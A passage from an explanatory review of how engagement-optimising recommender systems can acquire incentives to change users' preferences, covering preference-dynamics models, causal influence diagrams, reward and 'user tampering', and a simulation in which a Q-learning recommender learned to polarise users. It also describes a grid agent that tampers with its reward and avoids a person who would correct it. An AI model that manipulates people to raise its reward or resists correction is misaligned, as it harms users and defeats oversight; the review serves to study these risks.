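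| Company | Choose rewards, run trials, launch versions | Viewing time, retention and revenue over weeks | Yes, if trials last long enough to detect the effect |
| Platform and user | What the pair buys, posts or does elsewhere | Responses from friends, sellers and video makers | No users remain outside to react |

On its own, a ranking policy with fixed parameters applies the same rule in Keenville and Wearyville, so it does not pursue a change in anyone, though it can still cause one. If earlier training favoured bicycle repair because of its later effects, the fixed policy continues to produce those effects. A policy with a very long memory complicates this, because it might infer from the record how a particular user reacts and adjust to that user without any change to its parameters.

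A recommender with a short memory may still benefit from its past influence on users. Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, trained simple agents to find a goal on a grid. An agent with 16 adjustable weights per action that could see a path to the goal earned more reward than one with 64 weights and no path, so the path partly substituted for memory. The study did not involve people, but a user may store information in a similar way. A feed that keeps a record of only the last fifty videos can benefit from a taste it helped create a year ago, because the user still has that taste.

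A boundary drawn around the policy alone also fails if the policy is retrained on users' clicks. Arbital's *Cartesian agent-environment boundary*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, defines a boundary that only observations and actions can cross. Eating a psychedelic mushroom violates it, because the mushroom changes how a person thinks instead of giving the person something to perceive. Retraining on clicks similarly changes how the policy ranks items, so the agent has to include the training loop.

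With the loop inside, the reward's horizon determines whether the system learns different rules for the two towns. Kuaishou's retention system, which rewards a user's early return to the app, would do so if bicycle repair brought people back sooner in one of them. A loop that counts only the response to the current video creates no such incentive to treat users in the same state differently, though a later section describes an experiment in which an outer loop of selection restored that incentive.

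Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, take seriously the idea of drawing the agent's boundary around the company. They describe companies' deployment of algorithms as "human-driven RL", in which the decision-maker may be a machine, an engineer or both. The company's actions include choosing the reward and running A/B tests, which show different versions to randomly chosen groups of users. In Keenville, a version heavy on bicycle repair would do well in a long enough test and the staff would launch it, whereas in Wearyville they would drop it. The Keenville staff might see only a rise in retention and never learn that tastes had changed. By the test of Kenton and colleagues, the company would still be pursuing the change, even though nobody there intended it.

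Moving the boundary out to the company also changes what can count as the reward. Sutton and Barto's rule places the reward outside the agent, but the company's staff can rewrite the reward used in training at any time. The company's task therefore has to come from outside the company, such as from advertisers' payments or investors' expectations.

When platform and user together are treated as the agent, a change in the user's taste happens inside the agent, like a person changing their own mind. This frame is sensible if the user sets the aim. Someone who uses the feed to learn to fix a bicycle resembles Bohr's person with a stick, because if the repair called for a different skill, the user and platform together would find different videos. The frame is poor for someone who drifts into hours of videos they never went looking for, because it treats the drift as self-directed when the platform's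 reward favoured it.

The user can also be seen as an agent, with the feed as part of the user's environment. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that each agent divides the world in its own way, and that what one agent treats as environment may contain other agents. Malenfant's *Reinforcing the World's Edge* (2026) shows that if the other agents' policies stay fixed during an episode, treating those agents as part of the environment doesn't change the remaining agent's experience or expected reward. If the others learn between episodes, that agent's environment drifts, even though the rules of the whole game stay the same. A user who is learning to resist the feed and a user whose interests are changing can both appear to the feed as this kind of drift. Models that treat the user as a second agent, covered in a later section, are designed to distinguish the two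 cases.

### Whether redrawing the line removes the problem

A fixed policy shows the same videos to the same people under all four boundaries, and those people end up with the same tastes. A researcher who compared them with a group that received random recommendations would find the same difference whichever boundary was used. So even if agency and optimality both depend on the boundary, and treating the platform and user together seems to remove the incentive to change users, that incentive can't be dismissed as a product of the description.

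Where the boundary is drawn affects what an analysis can detect, and Kenton and colleagues give two cases where drawing it wrongly hid an influence. One is a safety proposal by Tom Everitt, a co-author of *Discovering Agents*, and others. To stop a recommender from gaining by shifting people's opinions, they suggested rewarding it for the clicks a model predicts from the user's original opinions, rather than the clicks it gets. In a diagram of this system, no arrow runs from the changed opinion to the reward, so the design looks safe. But engineers commonly build the click model from past user data. People's reactions to recommendations then affect the data, the data affect the predicted clicks, and the recommender adapts to those predictions. Kenton and colleagues conclude that such a system is influencing people in a goal-directed way. A click model built differently might avoid this, but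 the diagram would look the same.

In the other case, the software has two parts: a critic that predicts the reward of each action, and an actor that picks the action the critic rates highest. An analyst who treats only the critic as an agent, with accurate prediction as its goal, will find no incentive to influence the world, but will find one if they treat the two parts as a single agent. Kenton and colleagues consider the second conclusion correct. Many feeds divide the work in a similar way, with one model predicting engagement and another component sorting the videos, so inspecting each part separately could fail to detect a system whose parts jointly steer its users.

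The choice of boundary also matters because engineers cannot build a recommender without making it. Gilbert and colleagues note that designers decide whether people are part of the system's state and whether their behaviour is among its observations, with consequences for privacy and manipulation. They also ask whether political instability comes from the mere presence of conspiracy videos on Facebook or from the company's decision to optimise a harmful measure. We cannot answer that question by analysing only the ranking policy, because we would then be taking the measure as given.

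To decide who should be held responsible for a change in users, it is usually most informative to draw the boundary of the agent around the company. People there could have chosen another reward or declined to launch the system. The ranking policy cannot choose its reward, and users did not choose it and often do not know what it is. This does not mean that people at the company intended to change anyone, and legal responsibility is a separate question.

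In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) propose that companies record these choices in a document that they update for as long as the system runs. It would state what the system optimises, the assumptions behind that choice, and the kinds of feedback the designers have considered. They distinguish feedback that a policy responds to, feedback that changes the policy, and "exogenous" feedback, which arises when the system alters the world around it. A lasting change in what people want is exogenous. In principle, designers could bring it within the agent's scope by giving the agent richer observations of users and a longer horizon. The system could then take account of its effects on people, but with a reward based on engagement, the same observations and horizon would also enable it to exploit them.

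## Models of users whose preferences change in response

Predicting how a recommender will affect people requires a model of how people change. Much recommender research assumes that preferences are fixed over time and unaffected by recommendations, as Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) note in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*. Researchers who drop this assumption have proposed several rules for how people change, some of which make opposite predictions about the same user and video.

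### Giving old data less weight

The simplest way to handle changing tastes is to let old data fade. Suppose a feed estimates what share of a user's viewing goes to each subject, and updates the estimate after every video:

new estimate = (1 − η) × old estimate + η × subject of the latest video

The rate η is a number between 0 and 1. At η = 0.1, the ten most recent videos carry 65 per cent of the weight. If a user who has only watched bicycle repair switches to cooking, the estimate will be 65 per cent cooking after ten cooking videos.

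When a user becomes more interested in cooking, the estimate shifts the same way whether the cause was the feed, a friend or a new oven, because the formula has no term for the cause. It also doesn't distinguish users whose preferences the feed has changed from users whose existing preferences the system has learned more accurately. Other models assume that recommendations don't influence preferences. Curmei and colleagues describe one in which the hidden features of users and items drift at random, and another that treats change as an external shift in item quality and average ratings.

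The same formula describes learning about a person when it updates the system's estimate of their taste, but it can also describe influence, when it updates the taste itself. Curmei and colleagues point out that their model of "mere exposure", the tendency to like things more after encountering them more often, is mathematically identical to a moving average of this kind that another research team had used to model listeners' tastes in music genres.

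Recent systems still measure changes in users' preferences without separating shifts induced by the recommender from natural ones. *MEMOIR* (2026), for example, divides each user's history into time windows and calculates how much the mix of categories shifts from one window to the next, how much average ratings vary, and what fraction of items are new to the user. On Amazon reviews, it ranked items better than a rival system for the users who changed most and least, but did worse on all four accuracy measures for the half of users in between. *MEMOIR* hypothesizes that this is because its method assumes tastes keep moving in one direction, while these users' tastes may go back and forth.

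### A hidden user state

To represent influence, a model must include a user state that recommendations can change. The system cannot observe boredom or taste directly, only clicks, skips and viewing times. The standard model for this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which adds to an MDP a set of observations and the probability of each observation in each state. The agent chooses actions based on the history of observations, which it can summarise as a probability for each possible hidden state.

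Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user is either keen on bicycle repair or tired of it. A keen user clicks on a repair video with probability 0.6 and a tired one with probability 0.2. The feed starts with no idea which applies, so it gives each a probability of 0.5. The user then skips a repair video. Keen users skip 40 per cent of the time and tired users 80 per cent, so the probability that this user is keen falls to

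0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 1/3

The next recommendation can change the user's state as well as provide more evidence about it. If another repair video tires a keen user with probability 0.1, showing one lowers the probability that the user is keen from about 0.33 to 0.30, before the user responds. If a cooking video gives a tired user a 0.2 chance of recovering, showing one instead raises the probability to about 0.47.

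This calculation requires the designer to know the hidden states and all the probabilities. Real systems, such as YouTube's REINFORCE system, usually use a neural network to summarise the history instead. The summary may not correspond to a definite state such as "tired".

### Attraction, aversion and reinforcement

Most hand-built models describe tastes and items with short lists of numbers, one for each attribute. If the attributes are comedy and news, a user with taste (0.8, 0.6) likes both but prefers comedy, and a pure comedy clip is (1, 0). The model multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results to get the user's affinity for the clip, which is 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8. A negative affinity means dislike.

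In Curmei and colleagues' model of mere exposure, taste moves a fixed fraction of the way towards whatever the feed shows:

new taste = taste + η × (item − taste)

With η = 0.2, the clip moves this user from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.84, 0.48). Extensive psychological evidence supports the effect, including a review of some 200 studies, but many of those used meaningless stimuli, such as Japanese characters shown to people who could not read them. In an experiment closer to recommendation, people saw pictures of invented products with different proportions. Each extra exposure raised the rated attractiveness of a product's proportions by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but by only 0.03 when the presentation drew attention to the product's unfamiliarity.

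Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, use a different rule, in which the change also depends on how much the user already likes the item. Add the rate times the affinity times the item, then rescale the result to length one. For the same user, clip and rate:

1. The amount to add is 0.2 × 0.8 × (1, 0) = (0.16, 0).
2. Adding it to the old taste gives (0.96, 0.6), which has length √(0.96² + 0.6²) ≈ 1.132.
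3. Dividing both numbers by 1.132 gives about (0.85, 0.53).

The user's taste for news has fallen from 0.60 to 0.53 although the clip contained no news. The rescaling causes this, because it lowers interest in the other subjects when interest in one grows. After ten showings of the clip, the user's affinity for it is above 0.99.

The two rules have opposite effects when a user dislikes an item. A user with taste (−0.8, 0.6) dislikes comedy. Under mere exposure, the clip moves this user to (−0.44, 0.48), which weakens the dislike. Under Dean and Morgenstern's rule, the clip moves the user to about (−0.85, 0.53), which strengthens it. Dean and Morgenstern took the rule from earlier models of opinion polarisation based on biased assimilation, the idea that people move towards views they already share and away from views they reject. They analyse the rule mathematically and do not estimate its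 rate from data.

A feed can therefore succeed with very little information about its users. It needs only one item that the user likes slightly, because showing that item repeatedly makes the user like it more. If each user repeatedly sees the available item closest to their taste, everyone near that item ends up with the same taste, an effect that Dean and Morgenstern call mode collapse.

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models a user as having a separate level of interest in each item. In its simulations, a click raises interest by a small amount δ, a skip lowers it by δ, and higher interest makes a click more likely. At an interest of 1, the chance of a click is 0.73, so with δ = 0.01 each showing raises interest by 0.0046 on average. At an interest of −1, each showing lowers it by the same amount on average. Small initial leanings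 therefore tend to grow. Jiang and colleagues prove that if the average push away from the middle stays above some minimum, interest in an item shown indefinitely grows or falls without limit, which they call degeneracy.

Jiang and colleagues then simulated five recommenders, each choosing five items at a time for 5,000 steps. With every recommender except the random one, recommendations and interests quickly narrowed to the five most self-reinforcing items. Random recommendations also produced degeneracy, but much more slowly. Exploration did not reliably help, because it could reveal which items were the most reinforcing. As a remedy, they propose continually adding new items so that the system can limit how often it shows each one.

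This remedy depends on the assumption that interest in one item has no effect on interest in any other. If watching one bicycle-repair video makes a person keener on all of them, new repair videos do not help, and the platform needs a steady supply of new subjects. Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021) object to this assumption in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* because recommenders depend on similarities between items. Curmei and colleagues consider unlimited interest in one kind of content implausible, but Jiang and colleagues note that their own results extend to interest that has a maximum and a minimum, where degeneracy means drifting to an extreme.

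Kalimeris and colleagues link the user's taste to the system's own estimate of it. The system gives each video a score *s* and converts it into a predicted probability σ(s) that the user will like the video. The true probability is

σ(s) + c × a(s) × 2.33 × s × e^(−s²)

Here *c* is the user's sensitivity, between 0 and 1, and a(s) keeps the result between 0 and 1. The final part, the "drift", is largest at moderate scores because the model assumes that people with firm opinions change little. With s = 1 and c = 0.5, the system predicts 0.73 but the true probability is 0.85. The system then raises its score, the user's liking moves above the prediction again, and the cycle repeats. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that if the items are varied enough, the system's numerical description of the user keeps growing, and the system and user never settle.

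The weakness of this model is that the system's estimates affect the user's preferences directly, as Curmei and colleagues point out. The formula applies to every video, so a higher score makes the user like a video more even if the feed never shows it.

Kalimeris and colleagues also ran an experiment at Facebook with users who had seen borderline nudity in more than a quarter of their videos over a week. For 37,000 of them, the team divided the scores of such videos by ten. Over three weeks, these users saw less of the material than an equally large control group, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2 per cent. The result suggests that the feed had been showing them more of this material than was good for engagement. But it does not test the drift formula, because the team did not measure tastes, and users who were bored with the material would also have become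 more active.

### Boredom, recovery and surprise

The rules so far mostly produce lasting changes, but people also tire of things and return to them. Curmei and colleagues represent this with hedonic adaptation, the tendency of pleasure to return to its usual level:

new taste = taste + η × (baseline taste − taste)

In the cited experiments, enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute, and enjoyment of a painting fell by about 12 points over three 15-second viewings. The formula fits these findings poorly because people tired of the particular thing in front of them, whereas the formula moves taste towards the baseline at the same rate whatever the feed shows. A model of boredom therefore needs a record of what the user has recently seen or heard.

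The third rule from Curmei and colleagues depends on surprise, the gap between a user's rating of an item and a weighted average of earlier ratings. Taste moves towards an item that is better than expected and away from one that is worse, by an amount that grows with the surprise. The rule comes from operant conditioning, the finding that animals and people repeat actions that bring rewards. In simulations with a recommender that always picks the highest-scoring item, a good video raises both taste and expectations until one video disappoints slightly. Taste then falls faster than expectations, so every later video also disappoints, and the user loses almost all interest before the cycle starts again. Curmei and colleagues know of no evidence of such cycles in people and acknowledge that the model may be at fault. They tested none of their three rules on data from a real recommender.

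### How simulators represent users

Researchers without access to a live platform test recommenders on simulated users. Mladenov and Hsu (2019) describe Google's *RecSim*, a toolkit in which the researcher specifies the users, the items, and how users choose among them. A user has hidden features, such as interests and satisfaction, and visible ones, such as age group. An item may have a visible length and a hidden quality. When the recommender shows a slate, the choice model uses all the user's features but only the visible features of the items. A user may therefore click on a clip because of its subject and stop watching because it is poor. A transition rule then updates the user's interests and satisfaction. The recommender records the click and the viewing time, and has to estimate the hidden features.

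Mladenov and Hsu say that RecSim is not meant to simulate all user behaviour faithfully. Its successor, RecSim NG (Mladenov, Hsu and colleagues, 2020), can also estimate a user model's parameters from data.

*SARDINE* (Deffayet, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) builds boredom and attraction into one simulator. Each user likes three to five topics, and each item covers two or three. The chance of a click is the item's attractiveness to the user multiplied by the chance that the user looks that far down the slate. If the user always looks at the top item and the chance of looking is multiplied by 0.85 with each later position, an item with attractiveness 0.6 gets a click 60 per cent of the time at the top and 43 per cent of the time in third place.

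After each slate, the simulator can apply two effects:

- **Boredom:** If one topic dominates the user's recent clicks, interest in it drops to zero for a fixed number of steps and then returns to its earlier value. In another version, the user loses interest in everything for that time, as if they had left the platform.
- **Influence:** The user's taste becomes a weighted average of the old taste and the items just clicked. This is mere exposure restricted to clicks, so items that the user scrolls past have no effect.

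In one SARDINE setting, the recommender receives the user's exact tastes and the time until each bout of boredom ends. In the other, it receives only the last slate, the clicks on it, and a count of recently clicked topics. Comparing the two settings separates the difficulty of planning from the difficulty of inferring the user's state. Because every session starts with a new user, SARDINE cannot represent changes that build up over months.

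Some newer simulators replace the update rules. In *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026), a simulated user reads each page of recommendations as text and decides what to click. Even convincing clicks don't show that the simulated user changes as a person would. *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (2021) cautions that modelling users realistically is at least as hard as building a good recommender. It proposes using deliberately extreme users to find out what a system might do.

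### Why the cause of a change is hard to identify

Suppose a user clicked on 60 per cent of bicycle-repair videos in April and 30 per cent in May. The user may be temporarily bored with the subject. The videos may have put the user off it for good. Or something outside the app, such as the end of the cycling season, may have reduced the user's interest. All three explanations fit the clicks equally well, but the platform should respond differently to each. It could tell them apart by showing a random group of users only an occasional bicycle-repair video in May, to test their interest, and by giving the other users a break from the videos afterwards.

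| Cause of the fall | Clicks in the spared group in May | Other users' clicks after a break |
|---|---|---|
| Boredom | Stay near 60 per cent | Recover |
| Lasting dislike caused by the videos | Stay near 60 per cent | Stay low |
| End of the cycling season | Fall to about 30 per cent | Stay low until the season returns |

This works for averages over large groups, but the comparison will not reveal that one user's bicycle was stolen. The feed also has to show something else during the break. If it shows cooking, a new taste for cooking may keep clicks on bicycle repair low, so the platform would need to randomise the replacements too.

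Ordinary logs are much weaker evidence, because the recommender chose what to show partly based on the user's tastes. A rise in viewing after more recommendations may also mean only that the videos were easier to find. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, stresses that estimates of viewers' preferences have to account for how recommendations influence their choices. Its model also allows earlier choices to affect later ones, which economists call state dependence, and can simulate what people would have chosen from a different catalogue.

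Without an experiment, inferring a user's original taste requires assumptions. Dean and Morgenstern prove that it can be recovered from ratings, at least well enough to distinguish it from similar tastes, if the items shown cover every attribute. For example, if a feed shows only comedy, the ratings are the same whether the user's other interest is news or sport. The proof also assumes that the ratings contain no noise and that the researcher already knows how tastes change.

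That last assumption is the hardest to justify. In the earlier example, Dean and Morgenstern's rule with a rate of 0.2 raised the user's affinity for comedy from 0.80 to 0.848. Mere exposure with a rate of 0.24 gives the same result. After a second showing, the two predictions are 0.887 and 0.884, a difference too small to detect in real ratings. Showing a disliked clip would easily distinguish the rules, because Dean and Morgenstern's rule predicts that the dislike will grow, while mere exposure predicts that it will shrink. But feeds built to maximise engagement seldom show people things they are expected to dislike, so their logs contain little of this evidence.

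More recent models also add influences that the earlier ones omit. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models users who act to limit how far their opinions drift. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) adds friends, as well as creators who adapt to their audiences. A user's next opinion combines the user's current opinion, friends' opinions, the recommended creator's opinion, and a pull back towards the user's initial opinion. In this model, a recommender that aims only to match users' current opinions causes the creators to form clusters.

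Suppose a user starts at 0 on an opinion scale from −1 to 1, with friends at 0.5 and the creator at 1. The starting opinion has a weight of 0.2, and the remaining 0.8 is divided among the user's current opinion, friends and the creator in the proportions 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The user's new opinion is then 0.8 × (0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.28. Friends account for 0.12 of this change, but a platform whose model left them out would attribute the whole 0.28 to its recommendation.

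## How rewarding engagement creates an incentive to change users

The rules in the previous section predict how recommendations change a user. A recommender benefits from such a change only if the change affects the rewards that count in training. To check this, researchers draw a diagram of what affects what and look for paths from a recommendation, through the user, to a reward.

### Causal influence diagrams

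A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) draws decisions as squares, rewards as diamonds and everything else as circles. An arrow from one item to another means the first can directly affect the second. An arrow into a decision means the agent has that information when it decides.

One of their examples is a system that chooses posts to get as many clicks as possible. The posts affect the user's later opinions, and the posts and those opinions together determine the clicks. The system has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if influencing that variable is a way of changing the reward. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a directed path runs from the decision to the reward through the variable. Here the path is

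posts → later opinions → clicks

so an incentive to influence opinions is possible. The opinions the user started with fail the test. The system might do better if it could choose them, but no arrow leads to them from the posts. An older definition ignored this limit. As Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, it implied that a chess program always has an incentive concerning its opponent's immediate resignation, even when the program cannot bring it about.

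The exact definition compares the reward with what it would have been if the decision had affected the variable differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feed can show an angry post or a calm one. The angry post makes the user angry and brings 8 clicks over the evening. The calm post leaves the user calm and brings 6, so the best choice is the angry post. Now imagine that the feed shows the angry post but the user stays as calm as the other post would have left them, and clicks only 5 times. Because 5 differs from 8, there is an incentive on the user's anger. In symbols, there is an incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, some alternative decision *d* gives

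E[ U(X_d) ] ≠ E[ U ]

where U is the total reward and X_d is the value X would have had under *d*. In this example, the anger is the whole reason for showing the angry post, which would otherwise earn less than the calm one.

Side effects create no incentive. If the angry post also makes the user lose an hour's sleep, but tired users click as often as rested ones, the feed has no incentive to affect sleep, even though the user still ends up tired. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) treat intention in much the same way in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. Someone who burns down a garage for the insurance money intends to get the money but does not intend to destroy a neighbour's car in the fire, because the fire would be just as attractive if the car survived. They prove that their graphical test for intention is identical to the path test.

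A path in a diagram shows only that an incentive is possible, because an arrow means that one thing *can* affect another. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) therefore says that a diagram can establish the absence of a goal but never its presence. A diagram also cannot show how strong an incentive is, and an analyst who leaves out a real arrow may declare a harmful system safe.

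The definition can also mislead in two ways. First, the inequality holds whether the influence raises or lowers the reward, so a feed may have a control incentive on boredom only because its best videos would earn more if they did not bore people. Second, the inequality must hold for every optimal policy, which matters when policies tie. In an example from Ward and colleagues, a user watches anything addictive and otherwise only what matches their taste. A recommender that always matches the user's taste earns the same reward as one that always shows addictive material, so training could produce either. In such a tie, one optimal policy might work by changing the user while another does not, and there would then be no control incentive under the definition.

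### Adding the user's hidden interests

Kasirzadeh and Evans apply the path test to the kind of recommender described in recent research. They begin with a naive diagram copied directly from the MDP. The state S₁ records recent recommendations and clicks, and the agent uses it to choose a recommendation A₁. S₁ and A₁ determine the next state, S₂. The reward R₁ depends on the difference between the two states, such as a new click. Every path from a recommendation to a reward passes only through recorded behaviour, as in A₁ → S₂ → R₁. Designers want the system to use these paths because it should show articles that people click on. The diagram shows no incentive to change the user's interests because they are not one of its variables.

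Suppose Alice and Bob are students who have just joined a media platform. It has shown them the same three articles about student politics, and both have clicked on all three. Alice is interested in politics, whereas Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. Their recorded states are identical, so the system will treat them alike. But if it now shows both an article on federal politics, Alice is more likely to click, so what happens next depends on something outside the recorded state.

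Kasirzadeh and Evans call this hidden variable θ. It stands for the interests that a user's recorded behaviour does not capture. They add an arrow from θ to the next state, because interests affect clicks, and an arrow from each recommendation to the next value of θ, because what people read can change what interests them. The diagram now contains a new kind of path:

A₁ → θ₂ → S₃ → R₂

The first recommendation changes the user's interests, which affect how the user responds to the second recommendation and therefore the second reward. By the path test, the system may have an incentive to influence the user's interests. Kasirzadeh and Evans also consider rewards based on behaviour missing from the state, such as time spent on an article. These rewards require a second hidden variable, but the path through the user's interests remains.

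The path reaches R₂ and later rewards but not R₁, so in this diagram a myopic system has no incentive to change users' interests. *MONA* (2025), which presents a method for training agents to plan only one step ahead, uses the same reasoning. It proves that an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has a control incentive on all later states and rewards, while an agent trained by this method has none beyond the current step. A later section examines whether short-sighted training removes the incentive in practice.

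Recommendations can also change who uses the platform. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a system judged on how accurately it predicts clicks can improve its score by driving away the users whose clicks are hardest to predict, even if no user's interests change. How far this applies to engagement depends on how engagement is measured. Losing unpredictable users may raise the average number of clicks per visit, but it lowers total viewing time unless the remaining users make up the difference.

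### When tampering is learnable and when a system exploits it

Because a path alone does not establish a motive, Kasirzadeh and Evans add a second condition. A system has an *instrumental goal* to influence a variable if it has a control incentive on the variable and the influence raises its expected reward. They then define user tampering at two levels:

- It is **learnable** if the system has an instrumental goal to affect the user's hidden interests at some step.
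- A system **exploits** it if, in at least one state, its learned policy makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned in a world where recommendations had no effect on later preferences.

Learnability is necessary for exploitation but does not guarantee it. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve performance, *revealed* if the learner would pick up that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* if the learner does behave that way. A myopic system can face an incentive that is present but not revealed, because its training never connects today's recommendation with next week's clicks. A learner may also fail to pursue a revealed incentive because it has too little data, because another incentive is stronger, or by chance.

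The definition of exploitation resembles the earlier comparison of two towns whose residents react differently to bicycle-repair videos, but read literally it covers too much. Suppose a user clicks on news with probability 0.5 and on comedy with probability 0.4, but watching three documentaries raises the probability for comedy to 0.6. A myopic system will learn to show comedy after three documentaries. If documentaries had no such effect, it would show news. Because the two policies differ, the system counts as exploiting user tampering, even though it never shows a documentary to gain later clicks. A feed that spaces out bicycle-repair videos to avoid boring people would also count. The definition covers policies that take account of how users change, and deciding which of them are tampering requires further judgement.

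### Reward tampering and transition tampering

Researchers had already studied a related problem, reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that produces its reward. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid, and its reward is

*d* × (diamonds in the goal area) + *r* × (rocks in the goal area)

The designer wants diamonds, so *d* should be 1 and *r* should be −1. But the agent can flip either number by stepping on certain squares. An ordinary agent does best by setting both to 1 and collecting everything. The same paper suggests that social media may be a real case, because if an algorithm's task is to serve useful content, influencing users' emotions to get more "likes" is tampering with its reward process.

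Kasirzadeh and Evans disagree with that classification. In a recommender, the reward function is a fixed rule, such as one point per click, and changing a user does not alter it. If a left-wing user becomes more partisan, a click on a left-wing article is still worth one point, but the probability of that click may rise from 0.4 to 0.6. These are transition probabilities, so Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering "transition tampering".

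The label depends partly on how an analyst describes the system, but the path through the user's interests is the same whichever label applies. An analyst who treats the user as a judge scoring each recommendation could reasonably place the user in the reward process. Everitt and colleagues accept that their concept depends on which part of the environment one interprets as the reward function.

A more important difference is that the grid has a right answer. The designer wants diamonds whatever the agent does, and the danger is that the agent's reward will stop matching that aim. A user's interests have no correct value that stays fixed while the system acts, because the recommendations help to form them. Several remedies for reward tampering depend on the fixed value:

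- A **direct learning** agent treats the intended reward as a fixed unknown and the user's feedback as evidence about it.
- A **counterfactual** agent maximises the reward function that would have resulted if the agent had followed a harmless reference policy.
- A **time-inconsistency-considering** agent judges the future by its current reward function, and plans for the possibility that its later actions will serve a different one. It therefore tends to protect the current function. In the grid, where the initial reward wrongly favours rocks, it avoids the person who would correct it and gathers rocks.

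Kasirzadeh and Evans reject all three for recommenders because each relies on an assumption called uninformativeness, which requires that the hidden values behind the reward not affect how the state changes. In a feed, the user's interests affect clicks, which are part of the next state. Removing clicks from the state would satisfy the assumption, but the system could then no longer learn which recommendations succeed.

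The proofs therefore do not carry over, but the methods might still reduce tampering. Everitt and colleagues expect their assumptions to hold only partly in many settings and recommend judging the consequences case by case.

A fourth remedy, the *time-inconsistency-ignoring* agent, does not need uninformativeness. It also uses its current reward function to judge the future, but plans as if that function will never change. In the grid, it gathers diamonds as intended, without avoiding the person or flipping the numbers. However, the reward function must not directly affect the rest of the world. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, note that work on reward tampering often assumes this. A person's tastes do not meet this requirement because they determine what the person clicks. A separate model of those tastes could meet it if the platform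 used the model only to calculate rewards.

Kasirzadeh and Evans worry that the frozen preference model used in the earlier proposal to reward predicted clicks would go out of date. For example, someone who became interested in politics without the system's help would continue to see little political content. A later section covers frozen preference models and the path-specific objectives of Farquhar and colleagues.

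### A simulated recommender that learned to polarise

To test whether a learning algorithm would exploit user tampering, Kasirzadeh and Evans built a small simulation. In each episode, a recommender makes 30 recommendations to one user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing news source. It earns one point per click. The discount factor is 0.999, so the last click is worth about 97 per cent as much as the first. The state contains six counts: how many articles the system has shown from each source and how many the user has clicked. The user's true click probabilities are hidden. There are five types of user, with these starting probabilities:

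| User | Left-wing article | Centrist article | Right-wing article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Moderate left | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Centrist | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Moderate right | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Strong right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

When a left-wing user is shown a right-wing article, the user's probability of clicking on left-wing articles is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1. The same happens in reverse for right-wing users, while the centrist never changes. Kasirzadeh and Evans capped these probabilities at 0.75 so that users would not click on everything from their own side. The rule draws on a 2018 finding by the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarisation.

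Kasirzadeh and Evans do not state the average factor, but an invented value of exactly 1.1 shows why polarising a user can increase clicks. Suppose the system has already identified a user as strong left. Thirty left-wing articles would get 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks on average. Starting with seven right-wing articles would get only 0.7 clicks from those seven, but would raise the click probability for left-wing articles from 0.4 to the limit of 0.75. The remaining 23 articles, all left-wing, would then get 17.25 clicks, for a total of about 18. With these numbers, polarising the user increases total clicks only if the system has at least nine recommendations to make, because a shorter episode leaves too few left-wing articles to make up for the clicks lost at the start.

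The learning algorithm was Q-learning, which estimates the long-term reward of each action in each state. The simulation has about 1.9 million possible states, few enough to store the estimates in a table. With a table, Q-learning provably converges on the best policy, given enough practice. Commercial systems more often use deep Q-learning, which replaces the table with a neural network and has no such guarantee. Kasirzadeh and Evans avoided it because it might have settled on a good policy that did not polarise users, even if a better one did. The experiment therefore tests whether polarising users is the best strategy in this environment, and is weaker evidence that a commercial system would find that strategy.

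After training on users picked at random, they ran the learned policy for 10,000 episodes with each type of user. For the two left-wing users, the policy had three phases:

1. **Profiling:** For roughly the first quarter of the episode, it recommended mostly centrist and left-wing articles, and the responses showed what kind of user it was dealing with.
2. **Polarising:** During the second quarter, it recommended mostly right-wing articles, which these users seldom clicked.
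3. **Satisfying:** In the second half, it recommended mostly left-wing articles, which the users were now more likely to click.

For right-wing users, the policy did the reverse. The centrist got mostly centrist articles, as one would expect, since the simulation does not allow that user to change. The policy therefore polarised the users who could be polarised and matched the centrist's existing taste, rather than pushing everyone in one direction.

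The same phases appeared with four types of user that were not in the training population, including an extreme left-wing user who clicked on left-wing articles with probability 0.5 and on others with probability 0.05. The strategy therefore did not depend on the exact tastes of the training users. But the new users followed the same polarisation rule as the training users, so the test does not show what would happen with people who change differently.

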